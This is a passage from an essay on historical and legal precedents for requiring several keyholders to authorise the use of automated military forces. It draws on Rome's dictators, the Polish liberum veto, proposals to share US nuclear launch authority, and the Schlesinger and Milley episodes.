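Rome had turned to a dictator the year before Cannae, after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene and killed the consul who led it. The other consul would normally have nominated the dictator, but he was cut off from the city, so the assembly elected Quintus Fabius Maximus instead. A command-key system would face the same difficulty if its emergency procedure depended on a keyholder whom an attack had killed or cut off.

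As dictator, Fabius avoided battle and wore Hannibal down. His deputy, Marcus Minucius, wanted to fight, and a popular vote gave him power equal to Fabius's. Mommsen, in *The History of Rome*, called the vote unconstitutional and absurd, because the dictatorship was meant to avoid "the evils of a divided command". According to Polybius, Fabius offered Minucius a choice between commanding on alternate days and taking half the army. Minucius took half. Hannibal soon lured him into an ambush, and Fabius rescued him with the other half.

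This is what Torges means by containment. Because the two men had divided the army, one commander's mistake endangered only half of it, and the other half was free to help. At Cannae, whoever held command that day led the whole army.

After the war with Hannibal, the Romans appointed no dictators for more than a century. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, after he had won a civil war. A law made him dictator without the six-month limit, gave him power to remake the constitution, and approved what he had already done, including the killing of his political enemies. Sulla curbed the tribunes' powers and later resigned the dictatorship. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, again in 48 and 47, and from 46 for a term of ten years. Early in 44 he became dictator for life, and a group of senators assassinated him within two months.

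Both men had victorious armies before they had the title, so the dictatorship only gave a respectable legal form to power they already held. Extending a familiar office was probably easier than founding a monarchy. Sulla needed an army before he could get his law, but an emergency rule that made a president sole keyholder of an automated force would itself give that president control of the force. This is a strong reason to have the machines enforce the expiry date of any emergency power, and to deny its holder any say over an extension.

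### One deputy against the Sejm

The Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, consisted of the king, a senate and a chamber of deputies. Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies, who had to decide unanimously. Dąbrowski (2003), in *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, finds that this principle applied almost from the beginning of Polish parliamentary life.

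For a long time, the unanimity rule did limited damage. In 1611, objectors struck out some resolutions while others passed. From the middle of the seventeenth century, an objection to any item voided everything the session had agreed, because the Sejm treated its laws as a single whole. This was the liberum veto, or "free veto". It meant that a deputy could stop a tax by objecting to something else, without having to argue against the tax itself.

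According to tradition, a deputy first used the veto to break up a session of the Sejm in 1652. An ordinary Sejm sat for six weeks, and an extension needed everyone's consent. Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, refused his consent and walked out. According to an account in the Polish magazine Teologia Polityczna, the chamber did not notice at once. The presiding officer, Andrzej Maksymilian Fredro, was still collecting opinions on the extension when another deputy reminded him of the objection. Fredro suspended the session and sent people to find Siciński, hoping he would change his mind, but they could not find him. After almost two days Fredro closed the Sejm, which had passed no laws. Because Siciński had left, nobody could persuade him or offer him a compromise.

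Dąbrowski says it was not unusual for a seventeenth-century Sejm to break up over an extension. Failures later became much more common. In the historian Władysław Konopczyński's chronology, only 12 of the 37 Sejms between 1697 and 1762 passed any laws. Of the 25 that failed, deputies formally used the veto in 16, and the other nine failed because of filibusters or procedural difficulties. The encyclopaedia article *Liberum veto* counts 53 failures in about 150 Sejms from 1573 to 1763. The failure rate was therefore about 35% over that whole period, but 68% from 1697 to 1762.

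The number of vetoes explains part of this. The chamber had roughly 170 deputies. If each independently had a 1% chance of wrecking a session, 82% of sessions would fail. With five veto holders and the same 1% chance, 5% would fail. The Polish record therefore overstates the danger of giving five people a veto, unless each of the five is much more likely to use it. They might well be, because a hostile government could concentrate its money and threats on five people instead of spreading them over 170.

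### Buying a refusal

Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how Russia, with help from its ally Prussia, came to protect the veto in the eighteenth century. Both wanted the Sejms to end without result so that the Commonwealth could not reform itself. Foreign governments also paid deputies to break up the Sejms. They needed only one deputy to block all legislation, whereas they would have had to win over the whole chamber to pass a new law.

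The veto's defenders worried about corruption by the king. He controlled appointments and could reward his supporters with land, so he might corrupt a majority, but he could not hope to corrupt everyone. Fredro, who had presided over the Sejm of 1652, became the veto's best-known theorist. He argued that wise people are always a minority, and that under majority rule the foolish and the corrupt would outvote them. Grzeskowiak (2004), in a study of Polish political writing, cites Konopczyński's judgement that Fredro was a doctrinaire who published in Latin, in Gdańsk and later in Frankfurt, to parade his beliefs before the whole thinking world.

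Fredro's defence of the veto is sound against a king who has to get laws passed to become a tyrant, but not against a neighbour who gains when the state does nothing. It also gives no reason to think that the one deputy who objects will be one of the wise ones.

Someone planning a coup would bribe keyholders to approve orders, while an invader would bribe them to refuse. Requiring more approvals makes the coup harder but the invasion easier, and under unanimity the invader needs to bribe only one holder. By requiring unanimity, the Commonwealth had in effect chosen the strongest possible protection against its own king, but this left it with the weakest possible protection against Russia.

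Historians disagree about how much of the Commonwealth's decline to blame on the veto. Konopczyński's *Liberum veto* (1918) did much to shape its reputation. *Funkcjonowanie sejmu w dawnej Rzeczypospolitej*, a Polish review of research on the Sejm, says that the book's French translation spread a negative view of Polish parliamentary life. Czapliński, who wanted to correct such judgements, still ranks unanimity among the most important of several causes of the Sejm's difficulties. Sessions were also short, and deputies often arrived with instructions from their local assemblies that left little room for compromise. Great nobles had their own troops and could treat deputies as clients.

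Konopczyński's own chronology gives some support to those who blame the wider constitution. Of the 25 Sejms that failed between 1697 and 1762, nine failed without a formal veto, so banning the veto alone would not necessarily have saved them. But the other 16 did fail through the veto, and filibusters are also more effective when nothing can pass without everyone's consent. Many deputies were willing to obstruct because of the wider constitution, and the veto allowed any one of them to succeed.

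### Confederations and the end of the veto

The nobles could get around the veto by forming a confederation, a sworn association for a stated purpose. A Sejm that met under a confederation decided by majority vote. Like the Roman dictatorship, this let the state act in a crisis without the agreement it normally needed. But a confederation gave power to a majority instead of one man, needed no official to authorise it, and had no six-month limit. Nobles continued to form confederations after a law banned them in 1717.

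Reformers wanted majority voting. Zielińska recounts that Andrzej Zamoyski, a future chancellor, urged the Sejm in May 1764 to abolish the veto. According to Grzeskowiak, the writer S. Sienicki published three volumes that year on a new method of concluding debates while keeping the veto. In 1768, under Russian pressure, the Sejm confirmed the veto as one of the Commonwealth's fundamental laws, which settled the matter for a time.

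Five years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the Sejm to ratify their seizure of nearly a third of the country. The veto, which these neighbours had protected to keep the Sejm from acting, would now have let one honest deputy block ratification. Their supporters therefore formed a confederation, which allowed the Sejm to approve the partition by majority.

The Sejm that met in 1788 was also confederated, and this time the reformers benefited. On 3 May 1791, while many of their opponents were still away after Easter, they adopted a new constitution. It made majority voting the normal rule and abolished both the liberum veto and confederations. A year later, nobles who opposed it formed a confederation anyway, at Targowica, with the support of the Russian empress Catherine the Great. Her army invaded on their behalf and overthrew the constitution. Russia and Prussia took more territory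 in 1793, and in 1795 they and Austria divided what was left.

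## Nuclear launch authority and the proposals to share it

Nuclear forces are the closest working precedent for command keys. American nuclear weapons stay locked until a coded order arrives, and several officers must act together to carry it out. But the president alone decides whether to give the order, a power known as sole authority. Since 1972, legislators and scholars have proposed many ways to require someone else's agreement first.

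### How one person came to decide

President Harry Truman did not personally order the bombing of Hiroshima. *All the King's Weapons*, a September 2025 report by Knight-Boyle for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the order to a July 1945 directive that the secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, had approved. The directive ordered the air force to bomb one of four cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and to drop further bombs as they became ready. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference".

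On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Marshall wrote back that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. Japan had offered to surrender that morning, so he also had a diplomatic reason to wait.

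Sole authority began as a restraint on the armed forces. A 1946 law moved the weapons from the army to a civilian commission. In July 1948, when the defence secretary wanted the military to have them back, Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could use it. In September the National Security Council adopted NSC-30, a paper that left the decision on using atomic weapons in war to the president.

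Truman also refused to share the decision with allies. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that neither country would use atomic weapons against anyone else without the other's consent, which amounts to a 2-of-2 rule. The 1946 law ended that arrangement. When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked in 1950 for a written promise of consultation, Truman said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed.

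His successors worried instead that an enemy could paralyse the force by killing one man. From 1956, Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, at first only against bombers attacking the United States. By 1959, certain commanders could respond to any major attack if they had no time or means to reach him. Until 1968, standing orders also called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Lyndon Johnson revised these orders on the unanimous advice of his advisers. The last formal advance permission appears to have ended in 1992.

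Advance permission had allowed each person who held it to start a nuclear war alone. Presidents could withdraw that permission partly because warning systems and communications had improved. With command keys, the surviving holders could act together instead.

### How an order passes today

If satellites detect missiles heading for the United States, officers bring the president into an emergency conference. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a list of prepared strikes. The president may ask for advice but does not have to take it. To give an order, he reads a code from a card known as the "biscuit" to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. The code proves who he is but does not unlock anything. The command centre then sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch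 time and the codes that unlock the weapons.

According to Knight-Boyle, sending the launch order could take as little as a minute. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews receive it, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch. Experts estimate that a president who learns of an incoming attack would have less than ten minutes to decide.

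Carrying out the order takes more people than giving it. A submarine reportedly needs four officers to launch. On land, five crews of two officers control each squadron of fifty missiles. The two officers in a crew must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. The access structure is 2-of-5, with a 2-of-2 rule inside each crew. The launch could still proceed if all six officers in three crews refused. One officer in each of four crews could prevent the ground crews from launching, although a command aircraft can launch the missiles when the ground centres are out of action.

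These rules stop a rogue crew from starting a war, but they provide almost no protection against a bad decision by the president. Crews in underground bunkers can check that an order is genuine, but they do not know why the president gave it, so they cannot judge whether it is lawful or wise. In Torges's terms, the rules protect the integrity of command but not its soundness. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (Singh 2018) similarly distinguishes the several officers who execute a launch from the one individual responsible for ordering it. Adding more officers to each crew would not constrain the president.

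The system has no operational record to show how it would handle a disputed order. Rudesill notes in *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* that it was created after both the 1945 bombings and the Cuban missile crisis, and that nobody has used it in earnest.

### Who else would have to agree

In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed requiring a president to get Congress's explicit approval before using nuclear weapons, unless Congress had declared war. His amendment made an exception for responding to a nuclear attack or to an "irrevocable launch" of nuclear weapons. The Senate rejected it 68 to 10, according to *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a Congressional Research Service memorandum.

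A full vote of Congress is slow and public. In the 1980s Jeremy Stone, who then led the Federation of American Scientists, proposed that a committee of congressional leaders should approve any first use instead. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter 2023) describes a later version by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, with six members: the House Speaker, the Senate's president pro tempore, and both parties' leaders in each chamber. A majority of the six would have to agree, so the committee could still act if one or two were out of reach. Whether the opposition could block a launch would depend heavily on elections. A party that controls both chambers normally holds four of the six posts, enough to approve a launch alone. If the parties control one chamber each, each holds three posts and can block a launch.

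Columbia professors Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2017 that the defence secretary should certify that a launch order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal. "Valid" means only that the order really came from the president. A defence secretary who thought an order genuine but disastrous would have no grounds for withholding certification, though he might withhold it anyway. The rule therefore requires approval from three officials, but only the president is asked to judge whether the strike is a good idea.

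In February 2021 a group of House Democrats asked President Joe Biden to give up sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. One option in their letter was to require the agreement of the vice president and the Speaker, who follow the president in the line of succession and whom he cannot dismiss. Lisbeth Gronlund and colleagues had already made a similar proposal. Jonas and McWhorter (2021), in *Nuclear Launch Authority*, objected that the Speaker often belongs to the other party and might trade approval for political favours. They would require the agreement of the vice president and the defence secretary instead. Once all three agreed to use nuclear weapons, the president alone would choose the size and type of the strike, so he could order a large strike even if the other two had agreed to a small one.

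Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu first introduced the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act in 2016 and reintroduced it in January 2025. The 2017 version was stricter than Fulbright's amendment, because even a declaration of war would not permit a nuclear first strike unless it expressly authorised one. Representative Scott Peters introduced a separate bill, the Nuclear First Strike Security Act, in May 2025.

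| Proposal | Who must approve besides the president | When the president could act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fulbright | Both chambers of Congress | After a nuclear attack or irrevocable launch, or in a declared war |
| O'Hanlon | Four of six congressional leaders | Retaliation, as in most such plans |
| Betts and Waxman | Defence secretary (valid) and attorney general (legal) | Under enemy attack |
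| House Democrats' letter | Vice president and Speaker | Retaliation, as in most such plans |
| Jonas and McWhorter | Vice president and defence secretary | After a nuclear attack on the country or an ally, or a conventional attack that threatens its survival |
| Markey and Lieu | Both chambers, by a declaration of war that authorises the strike | After a nuclear strike on the country or an ally |
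| Peters | Defence secretary (valid and legal) | Any use that is not a first strike |

Each approver in the table can block a launch alone, except in O'Hanlon's proposal, where blocking takes three of the six leaders. None of the rules lets the approvers launch without the president, so the rules only add ways to prevent nuclear use.

Knight-Boyle thought in 2025 that such legislation was unlikely to pass both houses even in the best political conditions. The Congress in which Markey, Lieu and Peters introduced their bills ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. The Democrats who take control of both chambers that day could reintroduce them. But a president can veto a limit on his own power, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

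### The line between first use and response

Nearly all these proposals let the president retaliate alone, because Congress or a committee could not deliberate while missiles were in the air. Whoever decides whether the country is already under attack can therefore decide whether the other holders have a veto. The 2017 text of Markey and Lieu's bill left that decision to the president, since it counted a strike as first use unless the president had determined that an enemy had already launched a nuclear strike.

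Betts and Waxman's exception to the additional approvals depends on "conditions of enemy attack," and Knight-Boyle asks how Congress or the Pentagon would establish that those conditions exist. A dispute over this could delay a justified response or confuse the chain of command. She quotes Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who says that warning is almost never absolutely certain. If a computer fault showed a hundred incoming missiles and the president believed it, he would treat his order as retaliation. The additional approvals would not apply, and he could start a nuclear war by mistake.

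The exception therefore guards against a president who attacks without cause but offers little protection against one who acts on a false alarm. To reduce that danger, William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina would end the option to launch on warning and take land-based missiles off alert, which would give the president more time without giving anyone else a vote. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems do not restart reliably after engineers switch them off. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and that whichever finished first would be tempted to strike.

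Conventional war makes the line even harder to draw. If an enemy army were overrunning an ally without using nuclear weapons, a nuclear reply would be first use under the 2017 text, and Congress would have to approve it. Jonas and McWhorter would let the president act alone if the attack threatened the ally's survival, which is a matter of judgement. A president is more likely to consider nuclear weapons in such a war than in peacetime, so the definition will be most open to dispute in the situations where it is most likely to be applied.

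### Speed, deterrence and deadlock

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark (2019) argues in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* that it should not. One person can act faster and more secretly than the 535 members of Congress. More importantly, she argues, deterrence requires an enemy to believe that the weapons will always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. If Congress might fail to approve an order in time, enemies may doubt that the order would be carried out. They could then threaten the United States or its allies more freely, and allies who lost faith in American protection might build their own nuclear weapons.

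The need for speed is a convincing reason to leave authority over retaliation unchanged, as most of the proposals do, but a weaker reason to leave authority over first use unchanged. At a 2017 hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Senator Ben Cardin noted that a Russian missile would take about thirty minutes to arrive. He thought a nuclear war was more likely to grow out of a conflict with a smaller power such as North Korea, which might leave time to consult. Rudesill similarly expects the decision to use nuclear weapons to resemble the planning of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden more than a response to a surprise Soviet attack.

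Whitlark's argument about deterrence is harder to dismiss. American governments have always refused to promise that they will not use nuclear weapons first, because the threat of first use is supposed to discourage conventional attacks on allies. An enemy who knows that Congress must vote may reasonably conclude that the threat is empty. Singh also worries less about lost minutes than about a public deadlock making American threats less credible. But neither cites a test of this effect. The 1943 agreement with Britain required Britain's consent, but it offers little guidance because it ended three years before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

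Whitlark would rather have the defence secretary and the attorney general discuss possible uses of force with Congress in peacetime. Jonas and McWhorter reply that a president can ignore consultation. Peacetime discussion would therefore add only advisers, not keyholders whose consent the president would need to launch.

Knight-Boyle raises two further objections to giving a second person a veto. First, an official the president appoints is unlikely to check him and has no democratic mandate to overrule him. Second, if the official is dead, cannot be reached or disagrees, the country may be unable to respond to an attack. Jonas and McWhorter partly answer the first objection by including the vice president, whom the whole country elects. To answer the second, they name the deputy defence secretary and the secretary of state as substitutes to decide jointly with the president if neither original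 holder could.

Requiring the president and either of the other two would be another way to reduce the risk of deadlock. Suppose again that each holder independently approves 90% of proper orders and 20% of improper ones. The three rules then compare as follows:

| Rule | Proper orders that pass | Improper orders that pass |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | 90% | 20% |
| President and either the vice president or the defence secretary | 89.1% | 7.2% |
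| All three | 72.9% | 0.8% |

The either-or rule stops nearly two-thirds of the improper orders that a president acting alone would issue, and blocks fewer than one additional proper order in a hundred. The benefit would be much smaller if the vice president and the defence secretary usually followed the president's lead, as members of the same administration tend to do.

After reviewing the alternatives, Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons. She means this as a criticism of the weapons, arguing that if no way of controlling them is safe enough, the only remedy is to eliminate them.

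### Whether Congress may limit the president

Mulligan finds no settled answer to whether these proposals would be constitutional. Congress could almost certainly refuse to pay for nuclear weapons, but whether it can tell the president how to use existing ones is disputed.

Those who think Congress can restrict the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons cite its powers to declare war, raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. The Supreme Court has also enforced Congress's limits on a president in wartime. In 1804, it held that the navy had exceeded a statute by seizing certain ships, although the president might have had the power to order such seizures if Congress had not legislated. The Court has never struck down a law for interfering with the president's power to conduct military operations.

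Their opponents say that the choice of weapon in a war belongs to the commander in chief. Salmon Chase, chief justice after the Civil War, wrote that Congress cannot interfere with "the conduct of campaigns". Singh adds that the Articles of Confederation had let Congress both make rules for the armed forces and direct their operations, and that the framers of 1787 kept only the first power. A president's claim is strongest when he is repelling an attack. Markey and Lieu's bill is vulnerable here because its 2017 text would have stopped him from using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on the United States.

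According to Mulligan, even requiring the president to consult the defence secretary could arguably undermine the president's place at the top of the military, and a veto would go much further. Giving individual legislators a share of launch authority raises the question of whether they may exercise executive power. Judges often decline to rule on disputes about war powers, so Congress and the president would probably have to settle the matter between themselves.

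In the 1972 debate, Senator Jacob Javits was sure that Congress could keep a weapon out of the arsenal, but doubted that it could tell the president how to use one it had already supplied. This distinction may matter more for automated forces. By this reasoning, Congress would have a stronger legal case if it refused to buy machines that need only one official's authorization than if it bought them and later required a second official's. A president could still argue that the purchase condition was in effect a limit on command, and no court has decided the question.

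### Other nuclear states

Singh ranks the United States, Britain, France and North Korea among the most centralised systems for authorising nuclear launches, and describes those of India, Pakistan, China and Israel as more collective. He places Russia in between, but says it is difficult to identify exactly who has the authority there.

Published rules support part of this ranking. The British government says that only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. India announced in January 2003 that only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can do so. A Pakistani law of 2010 gives control to a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, also under the prime minister. Russia's doctrine of November 2024 leaves the decision to the president. Press accounts have long said that the Russian defence minister and the chief of the general staff carry briefcases like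 the president's, but it is not publicly known whether the president needs their agreement.

Members of a formal council may have no veto in practice. The rest of India's Political Council are only advisers if the prime minister can overrule them, and Pakistan's civilians are no check if the generals can act without them. Both countries still tell their enemies that a group will decide, and neither seems to think that this ruins its deterrent. This is evidence against Whitlark, but only modest evidence, because outsiders cannot see how either group would behave in a crisis.

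### Why an automated army is a different case

No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945. An automated conventional force would need daily orders to patrol, move supplies, shoot down drones or hold a road. Two cabinet members could certify a single nuclear strike, but they could not certify each order to an automated army, so they could approve only whole operations.

The exception for retaliation would also apply far more often to automated forces than to nuclear weapons, where it covers a rare catastrophe. An army in a border conflict may come under fire every night, so a president who could act alone whenever the enemy had attacked would seldom need another key holder's consent. A workable exception would have to limit the response as well as specify the trigger, for example by allowing machines to intercept incoming weapons but not to cross the border.

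The proposals to share nuclear authority concern only the decision to launch, because nobody can recall a missile. Approval for an automated operation can expire, so a hasty first decision is less dangerous and getting every key holder's consent before the force moves is less necessary.

Nuclear weapons are also of little use for seizing power at home, whereas a president could use an obedient automated army to occupy a parliament or arrest his opponents. Whitlark's case for sole authority depends on the need to make foreign enemies fear a quick response, so it does not justify letting one person send automated forces into the capital.

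## Senior officers and officials as a check: Schlesinger in 1974 and Milley in 2021

American law gives no one a veto over a presidential order to use force, but two senior officials reportedly told officers to involve them before acting on orders from the White House. James Schlesinger was defence secretary in the summer of 1974, when the Watergate scandal was about to drive Richard Nixon from office. General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the heads of the armed services, when supporters of Donald Trump attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Giving the defence secretary or the senior officer a command key share would turn such an improvised request into a legal power.

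### Schlesinger's request

Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974. On 22 August the Washington Post reported that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs had watched for orders to military units from outside the normal chain of command, according to The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History*. Three days later the New York Times quoted a senior Pentagon official who said Schlesinger had worried that Nixon or an aide might contact units directly and tell them to block the "constitutional process". The official called the concern hypothetical, as TIME recounts. Schlesinger himself was the source of the reports. He had talked at a press luncheon, and the new president, Gerald Ford, was stunned to find out, according to the Department of Defense's official history, *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*.

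The journalist Seymour Hersh published a fuller account nine years later, which UPI's *Schlesinger worried Nixon might call out Marines* (1983) summarised. About two weeks before Nixon's resignation, Schlesinger called in General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and asked for a commitment that none of the chiefs would respond to a White House order to use force without immediately informing Schlesinger. Brown passed this on to the other chiefs. One, whom Hersh did not name, remembered everyone looking at their fingernails in shock, and said that if they agreed on anything, it was that Schlesinger was "coming unglued". Schlesinger also found out how quickly the 82nd Airborne Division could reach Washington, in case he needed it to counter the Marines stationed nearby.

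In other versions the request is stronger. Schlesinger later recalled telling officers not to act on any White House order that bypassed him, and to send it to him instead. According to an obituary in TIME, he ordered the military to disregard White House orders unless he or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had cleared them. In Hersh's version Schlesinger would only have learned of an order, but in the obituary's version Nixon would have needed one of two subordinates to agree before he could use force.

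History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the whole story comes from Schlesinger and is false. Brown sent commanders a message on 8 August advising more vigilance, but the two messages sent in Schlesinger's name the next day only conveyed Ford's greetings and pledged loyalty to him. Brown also told Ford that there had been no alert and that headquarters had no recorded messages from Schlesinger's office.

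None of this rules out a private conversation, and The Daily Beast reasonably suggests that anyone was unlikely to have written down such an order. Hersh's unnamed chief is a second source, though nobody can check his account. Minutes of the chiefs' meetings might have settled the matter, but that same August the chiefs destroyed all their minutes back to 1947, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Staff Letter, 25 January 1993* (1994). Schlesinger probably asked Brown to keep him informed. The evidence that he told officers to ignore the president, or that he mentioned nuclear weapons, is much weaker.

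### Milley's meeting and telephone calls

On 8 January 2021 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, called Milley to ask whether Trump could launch nuclear weapons. Milley described the call that September in a memorandum to Congress, *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (Milley, 2021). He told her that the president alone could order a launch but "doesn't launch them alone", and repeatedly assured her that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch. Because only the president could order a launch, Milley had better grounds for ruling out an unauthorised launch than an illegal one.

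After the call, Milley met the vice chairman, several other officers and a watch officer from the Pentagon command centre that would pass on a launch order. He wrote in his memorandum that they met "to refresh on these procedures" and that he immediately told the acting defence secretary, Christopher Miller, about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command.

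Bob Woodward and Robert Costa tell the story more dramatically in their book *Peril* (2021). They write that Milley told the officers to follow the procedure whatever anyone said, reminded them that he was part of it, and had each confirm they understood. An analysis in Just Security (2022) describes this as an instruction not to transmit presidential orders before consulting him. It adds that the Joint Chiefs reportedly planned to resign one after another if Trump rejected their advice and issued reckless or illegal orders.

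The memorandum explains why Milley held the meeting but does not quote what he told the officers, so it doesn't settle which account is right. He was doing his job if he reminded them to include him as the rules required, but he was claiming a veto if he meant that they should wait for him even when the president told them not to.

*Peril* also reported two calls to General Li Zuocheng, Milley's Chinese counterpart, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. The book called them secret and said Milley had promised to warn China if he were ordered to attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). Task & Purpose reported Milley's testimony that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an American attack, and that civilian officials knew of the calls. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second, which the Chinese had requested, according to a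 transcript of the hearing from Rev (2021). Soon afterwards Milley told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about the second call, and briefed Miller. Miller said publicly that he had not authorised secret calls.

The calls were hardly secret, since so many people witnessed them. The reported promise is more serious, because a general who warned an enemy could ruin a lawful surprise attack. Milley told the House that he was not going to tip off any enemy about American plans.

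### What the law gave each man

By law, operational orders go from the president to the defence secretary and then to the commanders in the field, unless the president directs otherwise. In 1974 they also passed "through" the Joint Chiefs, which according to the Cato Institute meant that the chiefs transmitted orders but did not originate them. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 moved the chiefs' collective duties to the chairman, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Organizational Development of the JCS* explains. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president and the defence secretary. He outranks every other officer, but the law forbids him to command any forces.

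Schlesinger therefore had a better legal position than Milley. Orders normally passed through him, so asking to hear of any that did not was close to enforcing the usual route. But he had no right to stop an order that Nixon had deliberately sent around him. He was also a civilian, so he was not asking officers to put military judgement above civilian judgement. In a crisis they would have had to choose between two civilian superiors, and the president clearly had more legal authority.

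Milley acknowledged that he was not in the chain of command. He described himself as part of a "chain of communication", under a plan signed by Trump that routed orders to commanders through the chairman "unless otherwise directed". Trump could have removed him from that route with a one-sentence order. According to Just Security, a president can secretly change or withdraw the directives underlying the whole nuclear procedure at any time. Milley could delay an order only if the officers in the command centre brought it to him first.

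### Whether the checks would have held

Neither president gave the order his subordinates feared, so nobody knows whether these arrangements would have worked. The arrangements relied on personal trust. Milley's officers knew him and practised the procedure with his staff every day, and some might well have telephoned him even if the president had told them not to. An hour's delay could have given advisers time to change the president's mind, or to resign and alert Congress. Woolf (2021), in *Defense Primer*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, similarly expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and changes more often than to refusal.

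But the president could have called another headquarters or dismissed whoever was delaying him. Schlesinger had less trust to rely on, since at least one of the chiefs he needed thought he was losing his grip. The absence of an improper order also proves little. *Reviving Strength Amidst Turbulence*, the Department of Defense's official history, says Schlesinger "ensured" that Nixon gave none, but there is no evidence that Nixon planned to.

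A defence secretary who wanted to seize power would take similar steps, asking the chiefs to check orders with him and finding out which troops could reach the capital first. Officers who heard only the request could not easily tell whether he was protecting the constitution or preparing to overthrow it. Ford disliked the precedent. When Schlesinger publicly suggested that commanders might have taken part in illegal action, Ford called it a stab in the back for the armed forces.

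Ford came to suspect that Schlesinger would obstruct lawful orders too. In May 1975, after Cambodian forces seized the American ship *Mayaguez*, Ford ordered four waves of air strikes. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs, which the Daily Beast cites, that the first wave dropped no bombs and the fourth never took place. Schlesinger had thought using B-52 bombers would be excessive, and Ford believed he had deliberately ignored orders. If Ford was right, Schlesinger had moved within a year from guarding against a coup to disregarding a president's orders because he thought them unwise.

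Schlesinger needed the chiefs to tell him about an order, and Milley needed watch officers to call him. In an automated force, an official who distrusts the president would instead need a share of the key, or machines that automatically notify him of orders.

### The duty to refuse unlawful orders

American troops must obey lawful orders, and a court-martial can punish them if they do not. The Manual for Courts-Martial lets them presume that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys takes the risk of being wrong. The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Lieutenant William Calley was convicted after American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. He said he had been following orders, but the highest military court upheld his conviction in 1973 because an order to kill the villagers would have been manifestly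 unlawful.

Few questions about whether to start a military operation are that clear. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia, partly because he thought the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him. The highest military court upheld the conviction in 2001, leaving the legality of the deployment to the president and Congress. A soldier therefore risks much less by refusing to shoot a prisoner than by refusing to join an unauthorised war. The same uncertainty would help Davidson's general, who orders a corps into Washington with a signed legal opinion in hand.

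Senior officers have more chance to raise legal questions than soldiers do. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of the nuclear forces, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2017 that the military does not blindly follow orders. He said it had been his job, along with other senior leaders, to make sure any nuclear order met the legal tests of necessity, distinction (between military targets and civilians) and proportionality. When a senator asked what would happen if he told the president he was not ready to proceed, Kehler replied that he did not know exactly.

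The duty to refuse became a political dispute in November 2025. Six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, posted a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Pentagon answered that troops must presume orders to be lawful and that personal beliefs do not excuse disobedience. It also opened an investigation of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain who is still subject to military law because he draws retired pay.

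In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension, and Kelly sued. In February a grand jury in Washington refused to indict the lawmakers, and two days later Judge Richard Leon blocked Hegseth's action, ruling that it probably violated Kelly's freedom of speech. The government appealed.

The lawmakers had a good case that they were only restating the law. Their critics also had a point, because the video named no illegal order and a nervous soldier might have applied its message to a lawful one. Leon's ruling offers little protection to serving soldiers, since it covered the speech of a retired officer who sits in the Senate. Someone on active duty who refuses an order still needs a court-martial to agree that the order was illegal. Fewer soldiers are likely to risk relying on the rule after the government tried to demote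 a senator for describing it.

### Obedience and civilian control

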